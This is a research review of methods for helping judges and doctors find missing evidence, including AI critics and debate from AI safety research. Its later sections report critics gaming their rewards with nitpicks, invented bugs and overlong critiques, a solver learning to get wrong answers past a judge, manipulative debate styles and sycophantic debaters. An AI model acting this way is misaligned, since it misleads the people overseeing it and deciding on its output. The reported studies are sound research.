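In a premortem, an exercise that Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. The experiment doesn't show whether that drop in confidence was justified, because it didn't measure how good the plan was.

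Deliberate reflection, which Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed for doctors, is a closer equivalent to gap-finding advice. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then does the same for alternative diagnoses and ranks them all. Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) tested reflection on 42 internal medicine residents and found that it made their diagnoses more accurate in complex cases but made no difference in simple ones.

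Less specific instructions have worked less well. Norman and colleagues (2014) told some residents to diagnose written cases quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer and was no more accurate. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) gave Japanese medical students one of two checklists after they had made a first diagnosis. A list of diseases that could explain the symptoms helped with difficult cases, but a general checklist for avoiding bias did not.

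### How counterarguments can backfire

Asking people for more counterarguments can make them more confident. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the feeling that one could have predicted a known outcome all along. They asked people to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Thinking of ten ways is much harder than thinking of two, and people asked for ten showed more hindsight bias. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely.

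Software that supplies the objections spares people this effort. It may still have a similar effect if it has to produce a set number of objections, because a judge who reads ten weak ones could reasonably conclude that no strong one exists.

Objections can also lower confidence without improving accuracy. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer cite a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people who listed reasons against their chosen answer became less sure of it. That is an improvement for overconfident people. But if a doctor is right in 80% of cases and 80% sure, her confidence already matches her accuracy. If objections lower her confidence to 65% without changing her diagnoses, she becomes underconfident and may order tests that her patients don't need.

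### Specific objections, knowledge and time

Most of the methods that worked involved an objection to one particular judgment. The car experts argued against a single price, and the residents worked through a single patient's findings. General instructions to be fair, careful or wary of bias did little, perhaps because people still had to work out for themselves where they had gone wrong.

People also need the knowledge to come up with an objection, or to judge one. The car experts who had heard 5,000 marks gave an average of 2.7 reasons against that price. Those who had heard 2,800 marks gave only 1.3, probably because they thought it was close to the right price. Their estimates had no detectable relation to the number of reasons they gave. People can recall only what they already know, so a judge who has never learned that a joint disease can develop for months before the first visit to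 a doctor will not think of it by reflecting. Outside advice could help her more than any of these techniques, provided she can tell a sound medical point from a bad one.

Finally, serious objections take time. Nemeth allows in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that someone who spends days writing out why a decision is wrong comes close to sincere dissent. Few courts or clinics could spend that long on every case. Practice can reduce the time somewhat. The middle managers whom Schweiger and colleagues studied made better decisions in less time once they had experience with the techniques.

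## How can a system work out what is missing and what would change the result?

People rarely notice that a fact is missing if they don't know it matters, so a system that points out gaps needs its own way of finding them. Some systems use a statistical model that also makes a prediction, which the designers hide from users. Others use a graph of arguments or prompt a language model. Each method can find only certain kinds of gap.

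### Weight of evidence

Suppose a doctor suspects a disease that 20% of patients with the same complaint turn out to have. Her patient has one finding that is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and another that is half as common. These two numbers, 6 and 0.5, are likelihood ratios. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and Le and colleagues used it to build their version of evaluative AI:

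woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, x is a finding, and P(x | h) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weights is the same as multiplying the odds by each likelihood ratio. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (one to four). The two findings change the odds to 0.25 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%.

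Le and colleagues' design shows the weight of each finding, here +1.79 and −0.69 in natural logarithms, and does the same for every rival hypothesis. A recommendation system would display the 43% instead. In their experiment, people had to say whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They saw the evidence for and against all three, but not the model's prediction. Le and colleagues also suggest that users discount evidence they consider unimportant, so a dermatologist could ignore dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion even if the model gives it a large weight. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the method to images by weighing concepts that the software finds in a picture, and demonstrates it on skin cancer.

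If all the hypotheses were equally likely at the start, a user can easily recover the hidden prediction by adding up the weights for each hypothesis, because the prediction is the one with the highest total.

The evidence also reflects the model's errors. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. The correct answer was high, but every participant chose medium, repeating the model's mistake without having seen its prediction.

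Adding up weights can also count the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues used a model that treats findings as independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If the patient's file recorded the first finding twice under different names, the model would multiply the odds by 6 again, giving 4.5, or a probability of 82%, although the doctor had learned nothing new. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by scoring each observation together with everything that came before it. Its system works out where a vehicle or ship is heading. For each possible destination, the system picks out the observation that best supports that destination and the one that lowered its score most. If a car drives past the turn-off for a petrol station, that is the main evidence against the petrol station.

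Weight of evidence covers only findings already in the file and hypotheses already on the list. It can supply counterarguments, but it cannot reveal that nobody ordered a test.

### What an unordered test would change

Suppose there is another test for the disease. A positive result is eight times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't, and a negative result is a tenth as likely.

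| Information | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| First finding | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Second finding | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Test positive | 8 | 6 | 86% |
| Test negative | 0.1 | 0.075 | 7% |

If the doctor treats patients whose probability of disease is above 50%, she would not treat this one at 43%. A positive result on the missing test would reverse that decision, and a negative result would confirm it. The odds only have to rise from 0.75 to above 1 to change her decision, so even a weak new finding would be enough if its likelihood ratio were above 1.33.

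In the model of diagnosis in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013), the treatment threshold is C / (C + B), where C is the cost of treating a healthy person and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. The threshold is 50% when the cost and benefit are equal. If the benefit were 19 times the cost, the threshold would be 5%. The doctor should then treat regardless of the test result, so there would be no reason to mention that the test is missing.

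*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes a related measure, the same-decision probability, which is the chance that a decision would stay the same if the unknown facts became known. The likelihood ratios of 8 and 0.1 imply that about 46% of patients like this one would test positive, so the decision not to treat has only a 54% chance of staying the same after the test. For another patient, also at 43% but with no useful tests left, that chance would be 100%, but a system that displayed only "43%" would not show the difference.

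Value of information measures how much the test is worth. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information V as R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal decider who sees V and R(∅) is the payoff of one who has to choose without it. In the doctor's case, suppose that treating a sick patient is worth 1, treating a healthy one is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without the test, her best choice is not to treat, for a payoff of 0. If she tests and treats only after a positive result, she has a 39.1% chance of treating a sick patient and a 6.5% chance of treating a healthy one. Her average payoff is then 0.391 − 0.065 = 0.326, so the test is worth ordering if it costs less than about a third of the benefit of treating one sick patient.

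Looking at one test at a time can miss useful combinations. If two independent tests each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a positive result, neither positive result would change the decision on its own, because 1.2 is below the required 1.33. If both came back positive, the odds would rise to 0.75 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.08, just over the threshold.

Guo and colleagues also estimate which available information people fail to use. They train one model on past cases to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone, and another to predict it from those decisions plus one other fact, such as a measurement on a chest X-ray. If the second model would lead to much better decisions, people have been neglecting that fact; otherwise, the fact is irrelevant or they already take it into account. A hospital could use this method to learn which findings its doctors tend to overlook, but it requires recorded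 outcomes, which courts mostly lack.

Errors in the model also affect sensitivity analysis, but some do less harm there than in a recommendation. Suppose the first finding's true likelihood ratio is 12, not 6. The probability of disease is then 60%, so a recommendation not to treat would be wrong. It would still be right to advise that the missing test decides whether to treat, because with a threshold of 50%, that holds for any probability between 11% and 91% before the test. However, a mistake in the test's own likelihood ratios could make a useless test look decisive, and the analysis leaves out any test that is not in the model.

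### Criticizing the decider's own argument

The methods above analyse the case without looking at the doctor's reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) starts from the person's argument. The user makes a decision, selects the facts it is based on, and states how confident they are. A statistical model then estimates how likely the decision is to be right given only those facts. It fills in the other facts with 5,000 sets of values drawn from its training data and averages the resulting predictions.

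Suppose the doctor decides that her patient does not have the disease and selects only the second finding as her reason. The model calculates an 11% probability of disease from that finding alone, so it gives her decision an 89% probability of being correct. It then checks her argument for three problems.

To check whether the argument is incomplete, the model adds each fact she left out. Adding the first finding lowers its confidence in her decision from 89% to 57%. Tian and colleagues set the threshold at a change of more than four percentage points, so the system would flag this finding as missing evidence against her decision. It would flag a finding that raised confidence by more than four points as missing evidence in her favour.

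To find unreliable reasons, the model removes the facts she selected one at a time. Without the second finding, its confidence falls from 89% to 80%, so the system counts that finding as a good reason. If removing a fact raises the model's confidence by more than four points, the system treats the fact as unreliable because it is evidence against her conclusion. If removing it makes little difference, the system treats it as irrelevant. Tian and colleagues left irrelevant facts out of the final version because pilot users felt overloaded.

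To find conflicts, the model searches for the set of facts that most strongly supports a different answer. Here, the first finding alone gives a 60% probability of disease. This is above the 50% expected from a random guess between two answers, so the system would present the finding as a conflicting argument.

For each problem, the system asks the user how their confidence would change before showing how the model's confidence changed. It then shows how often the decision was right in similar cases in the training data. In a trial, the method reduced over-reliance but required more mental effort.

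The threshold for a conflict is low when some answers are much more common than others. Tian and colleagues tested the system on house prices with three possible answers, so the threshold was 33%. But 63% of the houses in their data had a medium price, so the model would rate medium as most likely even without any information about a house. Almost anyone who answered "low" or "high" would therefore face a conflicting argument, whether or not they were right.

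The system also changed only one fact at a time, so it would miss two facts that matter only in combination. It counted an argument as "incomplete" only if the person left out a fact that the model already had, so it would not detect that the doctor never ordered the test.

Tian and colleagues' model was right for 87% of the houses in its test set. When it is wrong, its criticism can push a person away from a correct answer. The comparison with the training data may show that the model fits the data poorly. If the figures look implausible, the user may also suspect biased data and distrust the criticism. A bias that looks plausible is harder to catch, because the model was trained on the same records and its predictions will tend to match them.

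### Argument graphs

Weights of evidence link each finding directly to a conclusion, but lawyers and doctors also argue about whether the evidence is reliable. In the disability appeal, the doctor's note about swelling since early summer supports the worker's claim. The benefits office could reply that the doctor was only recording what the worker told him in October. This reply makes the note less convincing, but it is not evidence that the illness began in October. A weight-of-evidence model could represent the reply only by giving the note a smaller weight, and the judge would not see why.

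An argument graph can show the reply separately. Each claim is a point on the graph, and arrows show which claims support or attack others. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such graphs for evaluative AI. Every claim and every arrow has a starting weight between 0 and 1. The software calculates each claim's final strength from its starting weight and the strengths of the claims that support or attack it.

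In their illustration, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. If every claim starts at 0.5 and every support or attack has a weight of 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both get a final strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator gets 0.31. These strengths are not probabilities, so a doctor could not compare them with a 50% treatment threshold.

Users can challenge a graph by changing a weight or adding a claim, and the software then recalculates the result. It can also search for the change in weights that would bring a treatment to a chosen strength, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. Yin and colleagues note that several existing formulas guarantee that new support for a hypothesis never lowers its rank. It is unclear whether these formulas also prevent tiny changes in weights from reordering the whole list. If they don't, a sensitivity analysis could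 show that the result depends on trivial details.

Yin and colleagues want the system to rank the hypotheses but don't regard the ranking as a final decision. A ranking with one treatment at the top is still a recommendation, so a system meant only to point out gaps would have to show the graph without the ranking.

The proposal assumes someone has already built the graph correctly, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that extracting arguments reliably from documents is still a major obstacle. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that a language model could propose the arguments, each with a link to its source text, while separate software evaluates them. The links would help a judge spot an invented argument, but not one the model left out.

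### Prompted language models

A language model does not need a list of features or a ready-made graph to look for missing evidence. If a judge gives it the worker's file and asks what is missing, its answer may include the rheumatologist's letter, even though no designer thought to list referral letters.

Language models have been much worse at noticing missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models asked to identify what had been left out of a document did worse when less was missing. This is probably because models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate. Models did substantially better when placeholders marked the missing text, but adding placeholders requires already knowing where the gaps are.

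Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in medicine. They gave language models a consultation transcript and a clinical note about it, and tested whether the models scored a flawed note below a correct version. Depending on the prompt design, the models did so for 79% to 94% of notes with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of notes with omissions. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or having the model vote several times did not solve the problem.

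Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note helped more. The more sensitive of two versions caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, even though every missing fact was in the transcript. It raised false alarms on 6% of the correct notes. A fact that is in neither the transcript nor the note would be harder to find.

In law, the checklist can come from the rules themselves. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested language models on 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado. In 56% of them, the researchers had withheld facts that were needed for a decision. They define the gap as

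G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by the facts F}

where R is the set of legal requirements and F is the set of facts in the case. In their method, one prompt extracts the requirements from the official guidance, a second compares each requirement with the facts, and a third reviews the result. If an important requirement remains open, the system names the missing information and gives no decision.

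With an ordinary prompt, four AI systems from late 2025 recognized only 8% to 30% of the incomplete cases. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, denied benefits in 68% of these cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. With the checklist method, the same model recognized 89% of the incomplete cases, up from 8%, and its accuracy on complete cases rose from 84% to 89%. Telling a model to withhold a decision when facts were missing worked less well. This instruction raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90% but lowered its accuracy on complete ones from 85% to 68%, because its responses often requested more facts when the case already included enough.

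Afane and colleagues created the gaps by removing facts from complete cases. Real cases may be harder because their files also contain conflicting accounts and disputes about which facts matter. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, found that models got worse at identifying omissions and asking useful questions as the cases became more complex. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, the model GLM-5.1 included 77% of the relevant facts in its final memo but scored only 36% for asking the necessary follow-up questions.

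A checklist shows the judge which requirements the system has examined, but it cannot reveal one that the guidance leaves out. An open-ended prompt might find that requirement, but if the model names five missing considerations, the judge cannot know whether there is a sixth. Using both would catch more gaps, and a model trained as a critic might catch still more, but neither would guarantee a complete list.

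## How are AI critics trained, and how good are their objections?

A critic model is a language model trained or prompted to find faults in a text, argument or answer. Any chatbot will produce objections on request, but training affects which ones, because developers reward some objections and not others. Critics have repeatedly learned to earn the reward without becoming more useful.

Most research on AI critics comes from AI safety. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings become unreliable when the answers are too hard for people to check, so researchers built critics to help the raters.

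### Flawed summaries and planted bugs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries of stories and articles. People wrote example critiques, which the models learned to imitate. In the main experiment, labelers listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

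Labelers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults. A longer list could contain more bad objections, so the researchers included summaries that people had deliberately written with a misleading flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted objections valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The average number of valid objections was 0.96 with help, up from 0.62 without it.

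The biggest increase was in minor faults, although labelers found more serious ones too. Most of the model's objections were about something the summary had left out. This resembles pointing out a missing consideration, but as in the tests on clinical notes, the model could compare the summary with the full source.

Saunders and colleagues also found that models detected faults they did not state. They had models classify answers as flawed or sound and, separately, describe the flaw. Larger models generally wrote better critiques, but there was no clear sign that the gap between their critiques and their classifications was narrowing. A system that shows only its objections may therefore leave out flaws that it detects but cannot describe.

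Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors first added subtle bugs to model-written programs and wrote down what a good reviewer would say about each one. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Finally, OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model would rate highly.

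Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring errors. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could surely do better.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look better than it should, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out, and its critique may have persuaded some reviewers. Even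 with the critique in view, reviewers found that about three quarters of the alleged problems did not change the rating much.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a nitpick (a complaint too small to be useful). CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but many more than people did.

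OpenAI's researchers made this trade-off adjustable. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best.

Suppose 20 of 100 draft rulings contain a serious error. A cautious critic finds 10 of the errors and raises a false objection to 8 of the 80 sound rulings, so 56% of its objections are right. An aggressive critic finds 16 of the errors but objects to 40 of the sound rulings, so only 29% of its objections are right. The aggressive critic is better if checking an objection takes a minute, but possibly worse if checking means adjourning the case. Judges may also stop reading a critic's objections if most of them are wrong.

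Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft critiques often deleted comments and rarely added any. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and contained fewer invented ones. However, the contractors were reviewing code written by a model, whereas a judge would be filtering objections to her own reasoning and might delete valid ones.

### Rewarding what people approve of

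Human approval is the simplest reward for a critic, but CriticGPT's developers saw the weaknesses of this reward from the start. Style affects ratings, and raters may not be able to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique has missed. A critic can also exploit the reward by making many small, true objections that together look thorough. OpenAI told its contractors to prefer critiques without nitpicks, which reduced this problem but did not remove it.

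The planted bugs gave raters something specific to look for. Raters agreed with one another less when they rated critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings performed far worse.

### Rewarding better revisions

Another approach is to reward the critic based on what happens when a model acts on its critique. One model answers a question, the critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three versions of this reward on mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer.

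| Original answer | Revised answer | Reward for a right revision | Reward for the change | Reward for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made critics too conservative. The critics spoiled fewer right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The third reward made critics too aggressive, which a simplified calculation may help explain. It assumes that pressing for a change always fixes a wrong answer and always spoils a right one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, pressing for a change earns an average reward of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while leaving it alone earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The critic would earn more by pressing for a change whenever an answer has less than an 83% chance of being right.

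Xi and colleagues solved much of this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it also earns the reward for a correct revision. With this critic, a small model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46% to 58%. The critic judged 85% of the original answers correctly, compared with at most 71% for critics trained by other methods. On a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the model's accuracy rose by only about two points.

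*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) also found that a critic needs direct practice at telling right from wrong. Its model solves mathematics problems and criticizes each of its own steps. After learning to imitate critiques written by GPT-5, the model accepted 99% of its right answers but flagged only 11% of its wrong ones. After further training, which included a reward for correct self-assessment, it accepted 90% of its right answers and flagged 43% of its wrong ones. In both projects, the critic learned to give verdicts as part of learning to raise objections.

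Many tasks have no right answer for a program to check. For these, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use another model as the judge of each revision. They define the usefulness of a critique c as

CU(c) = (1/M) × Σ PS(yⱼ, y₀)

Here y₀ is the original answer and y₁ to yₘ are M revisions based on the critique. PS is 1 if the judge model prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. If the judge prefers three of five revisions, rates one as a tie and prefers the original to the fifth, the critique scores 0.7.

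With one small critic, this training raised the average score from 71% to 81%. Training the critic on direct preferences between critiques raised it only to 72%. But when models revised their own answers without a critic, they scored 73%, so most of the apparent usefulness came from having a second try. A critic could also exploit this reward by recommending whatever the judge model scores highly, such as more detail, even if the original had no fault.

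*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of good critiques from the effect of a second try. A weaker model criticized a stronger one, which then revised its answer. On a test of following instructions, the stronger model got at least one of four attempts right 72% of the time without critiques and 85% with them. The rate was still 82% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. On hard science questions, the rate was 75% without critiques and 77% with them, but it fell to 68% when the researchers chose harmful critiques in the same way.

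Jin and colleagues train only on critiques that precede a right answer and are also relevant and useful as guidance, because the first condition alone would let vague or irrelevant comments through. Checking relevance and usefulness requires judging the critique itself, which the revision reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Rewarding agreement with human critics

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) rewards a critic for making the points that people made. It trains models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. A reward for the right choice alone is weak, because a model that guesses will earn it half the time, even with a bad critique.

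Their method uses 12,000 examples with human critiques to teach a helper model which points a good critique should cover. The helper then writes such a list for each new pair of answers, including 48,000 pairs without human critiques. If the critique covers m points correctly, omits u and gets e wrong, its quality score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it omitted the other two points instead, it would score 0.75, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. The critic gets this score only if it also chooses the right answer.

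When one model chose correctly, its critique was unreliable in 26% of cases without this reward and 17% with it. A critique counted as unreliable if another AI model judged that it disagreed with the human critique.

The formula ignores anything outside the list, so an original objection that isn't on it adds nothing to the score. A critique that covers all five points and adds ten trivial objections still scores 1, although in practice the critiques stayed about as long as those from rival methods. In a court, this kind of reward would produce a critic that raises the objections lawyers usually raise, which is useful for a tired judge but less useful when the whole profession has overlooked something.

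### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training a model by having two copies of it defend different answers and rewarding the copy that a judge declares the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues unopposed for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Consultancy resembles a recommendation with an explanation, so these experiments also provide evidence on whether people decide better when they hear the other side.

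In the early experiments with human judges, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges in this setup were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. More skilled debaters also made judges more accurate, whereas more skilled consultants made them less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant passage, rather than from exposing bad reasoning. A judge may need that help with a thousand-page file but not with a short one they know well.

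Later studies tested debate on facts about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70% accuracy after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 79%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate but did not really change with consultancy (51% to 49%).

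The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group did. Debate's advantage is therefore smaller when comparing final figures (58% for debate and 49% for consultancy) than when comparing gains. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 46% to 65%. Among AI judges given no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

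Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. In their setup, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees. Debate helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present, treating the critic's view as evidence in itself.

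When debate did help, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject many more right ones. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique provided nearly all the improvement. That suits courts and clinics, which have little time for long debates between AIs.

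### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models on debates against copies of themselves. AI judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had this training. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

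In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to act as a critic, arguing against the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes accept it, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. (Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.)

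The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room for complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to mislead the judge unless something restrains it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

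A more direct approach would reward the critic whenever the judge ends up right. This requires known answers, and when Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train critics to convince the judge, progress was slow. They suggest that the judge was too erratic and too hard to persuade. A critic given the answer could also be rewarded for a false argument, as long as it moved the judge towards that answer. Its objections would then amount to an unstated recommendation.

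### Persuasive critics and agreeable critics

AI critics trained on human judges' decisions will learn to use tricks if tricks persuade those judges more easily than better evidence does. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of such tricks on 369 people who read AI debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style based on anchoring, unnecessary jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, while the stories and the opponent's speeches stayed the same.

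Manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The researchers used it equally for the guilty and the innocent suspect, so it did not help people find the truth. The study was too small to show which of the four styles of manipulation worked. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical rhetorical trick may have less effect. However, training an AI critic also selects for arguments that succeed, and does so over far more attempts.

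This experiment shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that training produced a manipulative critic. Kenton and colleagues' wordy critic and Wells and colleagues' spurious objections are more direct evidence, although both critics were trying to persuade AI judges. Kenton and colleagues also cite research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but flawed answers.

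The opposite danger is sycophancy, which here means avoiding criticism of the user's view. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models tended to choose positions that suited the judge's described character, even over positions they had favoured beforehand. If the judge in the disability appeal leans towards dismissal, a critic with the same tendency might criticize her paragraph numbering but not mention the October date. The list of objections would then leave her more confident in her view.

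One precaution is to withhold the user's opinion from the critic, as Carro and colleagues did with their debaters. The critic then cannot aim its counterarguments at the user's conclusion, but it can still give the strongest objection to each possible outcome. Covering every outcome makes the advice longer, and a judge using it has to read objections to rulings she did not intend to make.

### Where nobody can check the objection

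Nearly all of these critics worked on code, mathematics, logic puzzles or summaries, where a program can test the answer or a reader can compare the summary with its source. Yu and colleagues included ordinary conversation and Li and colleagues included creative writing, but they relied on other models' preferences or human opinions to decide what counted as good. Elasky and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings carry over to fields without a checker.

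One way to train a critic for such fields is to plant errors, as was done for CriticGPT. A lawyer could take a sound ruling and misstate the date the insurance ended, or delete the paragraph on the family doctor's note. Raters would then know what a good critique should mention. But McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ from natural ones, and the difference may be greater for human reasoning. A judge who has anchored on 1 October may write a ruling in which every sentence is true but the early-summer swelling gets too little weight. Experts might well disagree about whether an objection to that ruling is valid.

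Rewards based on revision are also harder to use with people. A language model will revise thousands of answers and usually does something with each comment, while a doctor might revise a few dozen, ignore half the comments and resent some of them. Developers could train the critic on a model that imitates the doctor, but the critic would then learn which comments change the model's answers rather than the doctor's. The critic would also see only the reasons the doctor wrote down. If she suspected an infection because of how the patient looked but left that out of her note, the critic might wrongly call her reasoning incomplete.

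False objections also do more harm in court than in programming. A programmer can often run the code to see whether a bug is real, but a judge has no such test for a medical claim. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped when the critic knew more than the judge and the judge checked its claims. When the judge is a person, these conditions may conflict, because she is least able to check the critic on subjects where it knows much more than she does. Links to sources, like those proposed for argument graphs, would make some of the critic's claims easier to check.

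## How can one tell whether human judgment has actually improved?

A court that installs an AI critic needs evidence that its judges rule better with it than without it. The easiest things to measure are whether users like and trust the tool, how much time it saves and how often they agree with it, but none of these shows whether decisions improved.

### Satisfaction, trust, speed and agreement

People can like a tool that makes their decisions worse. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on cognitive forcing, participants tended to prefer the designs that helped them less.

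*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argues that measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. People may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with them, without ever checking its advice, or they may have to rely on a system they distrust.

Greater confidence is not a reliable sign of better judgment either. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered hard reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. In some conditions, their confidence rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they made the right choice.

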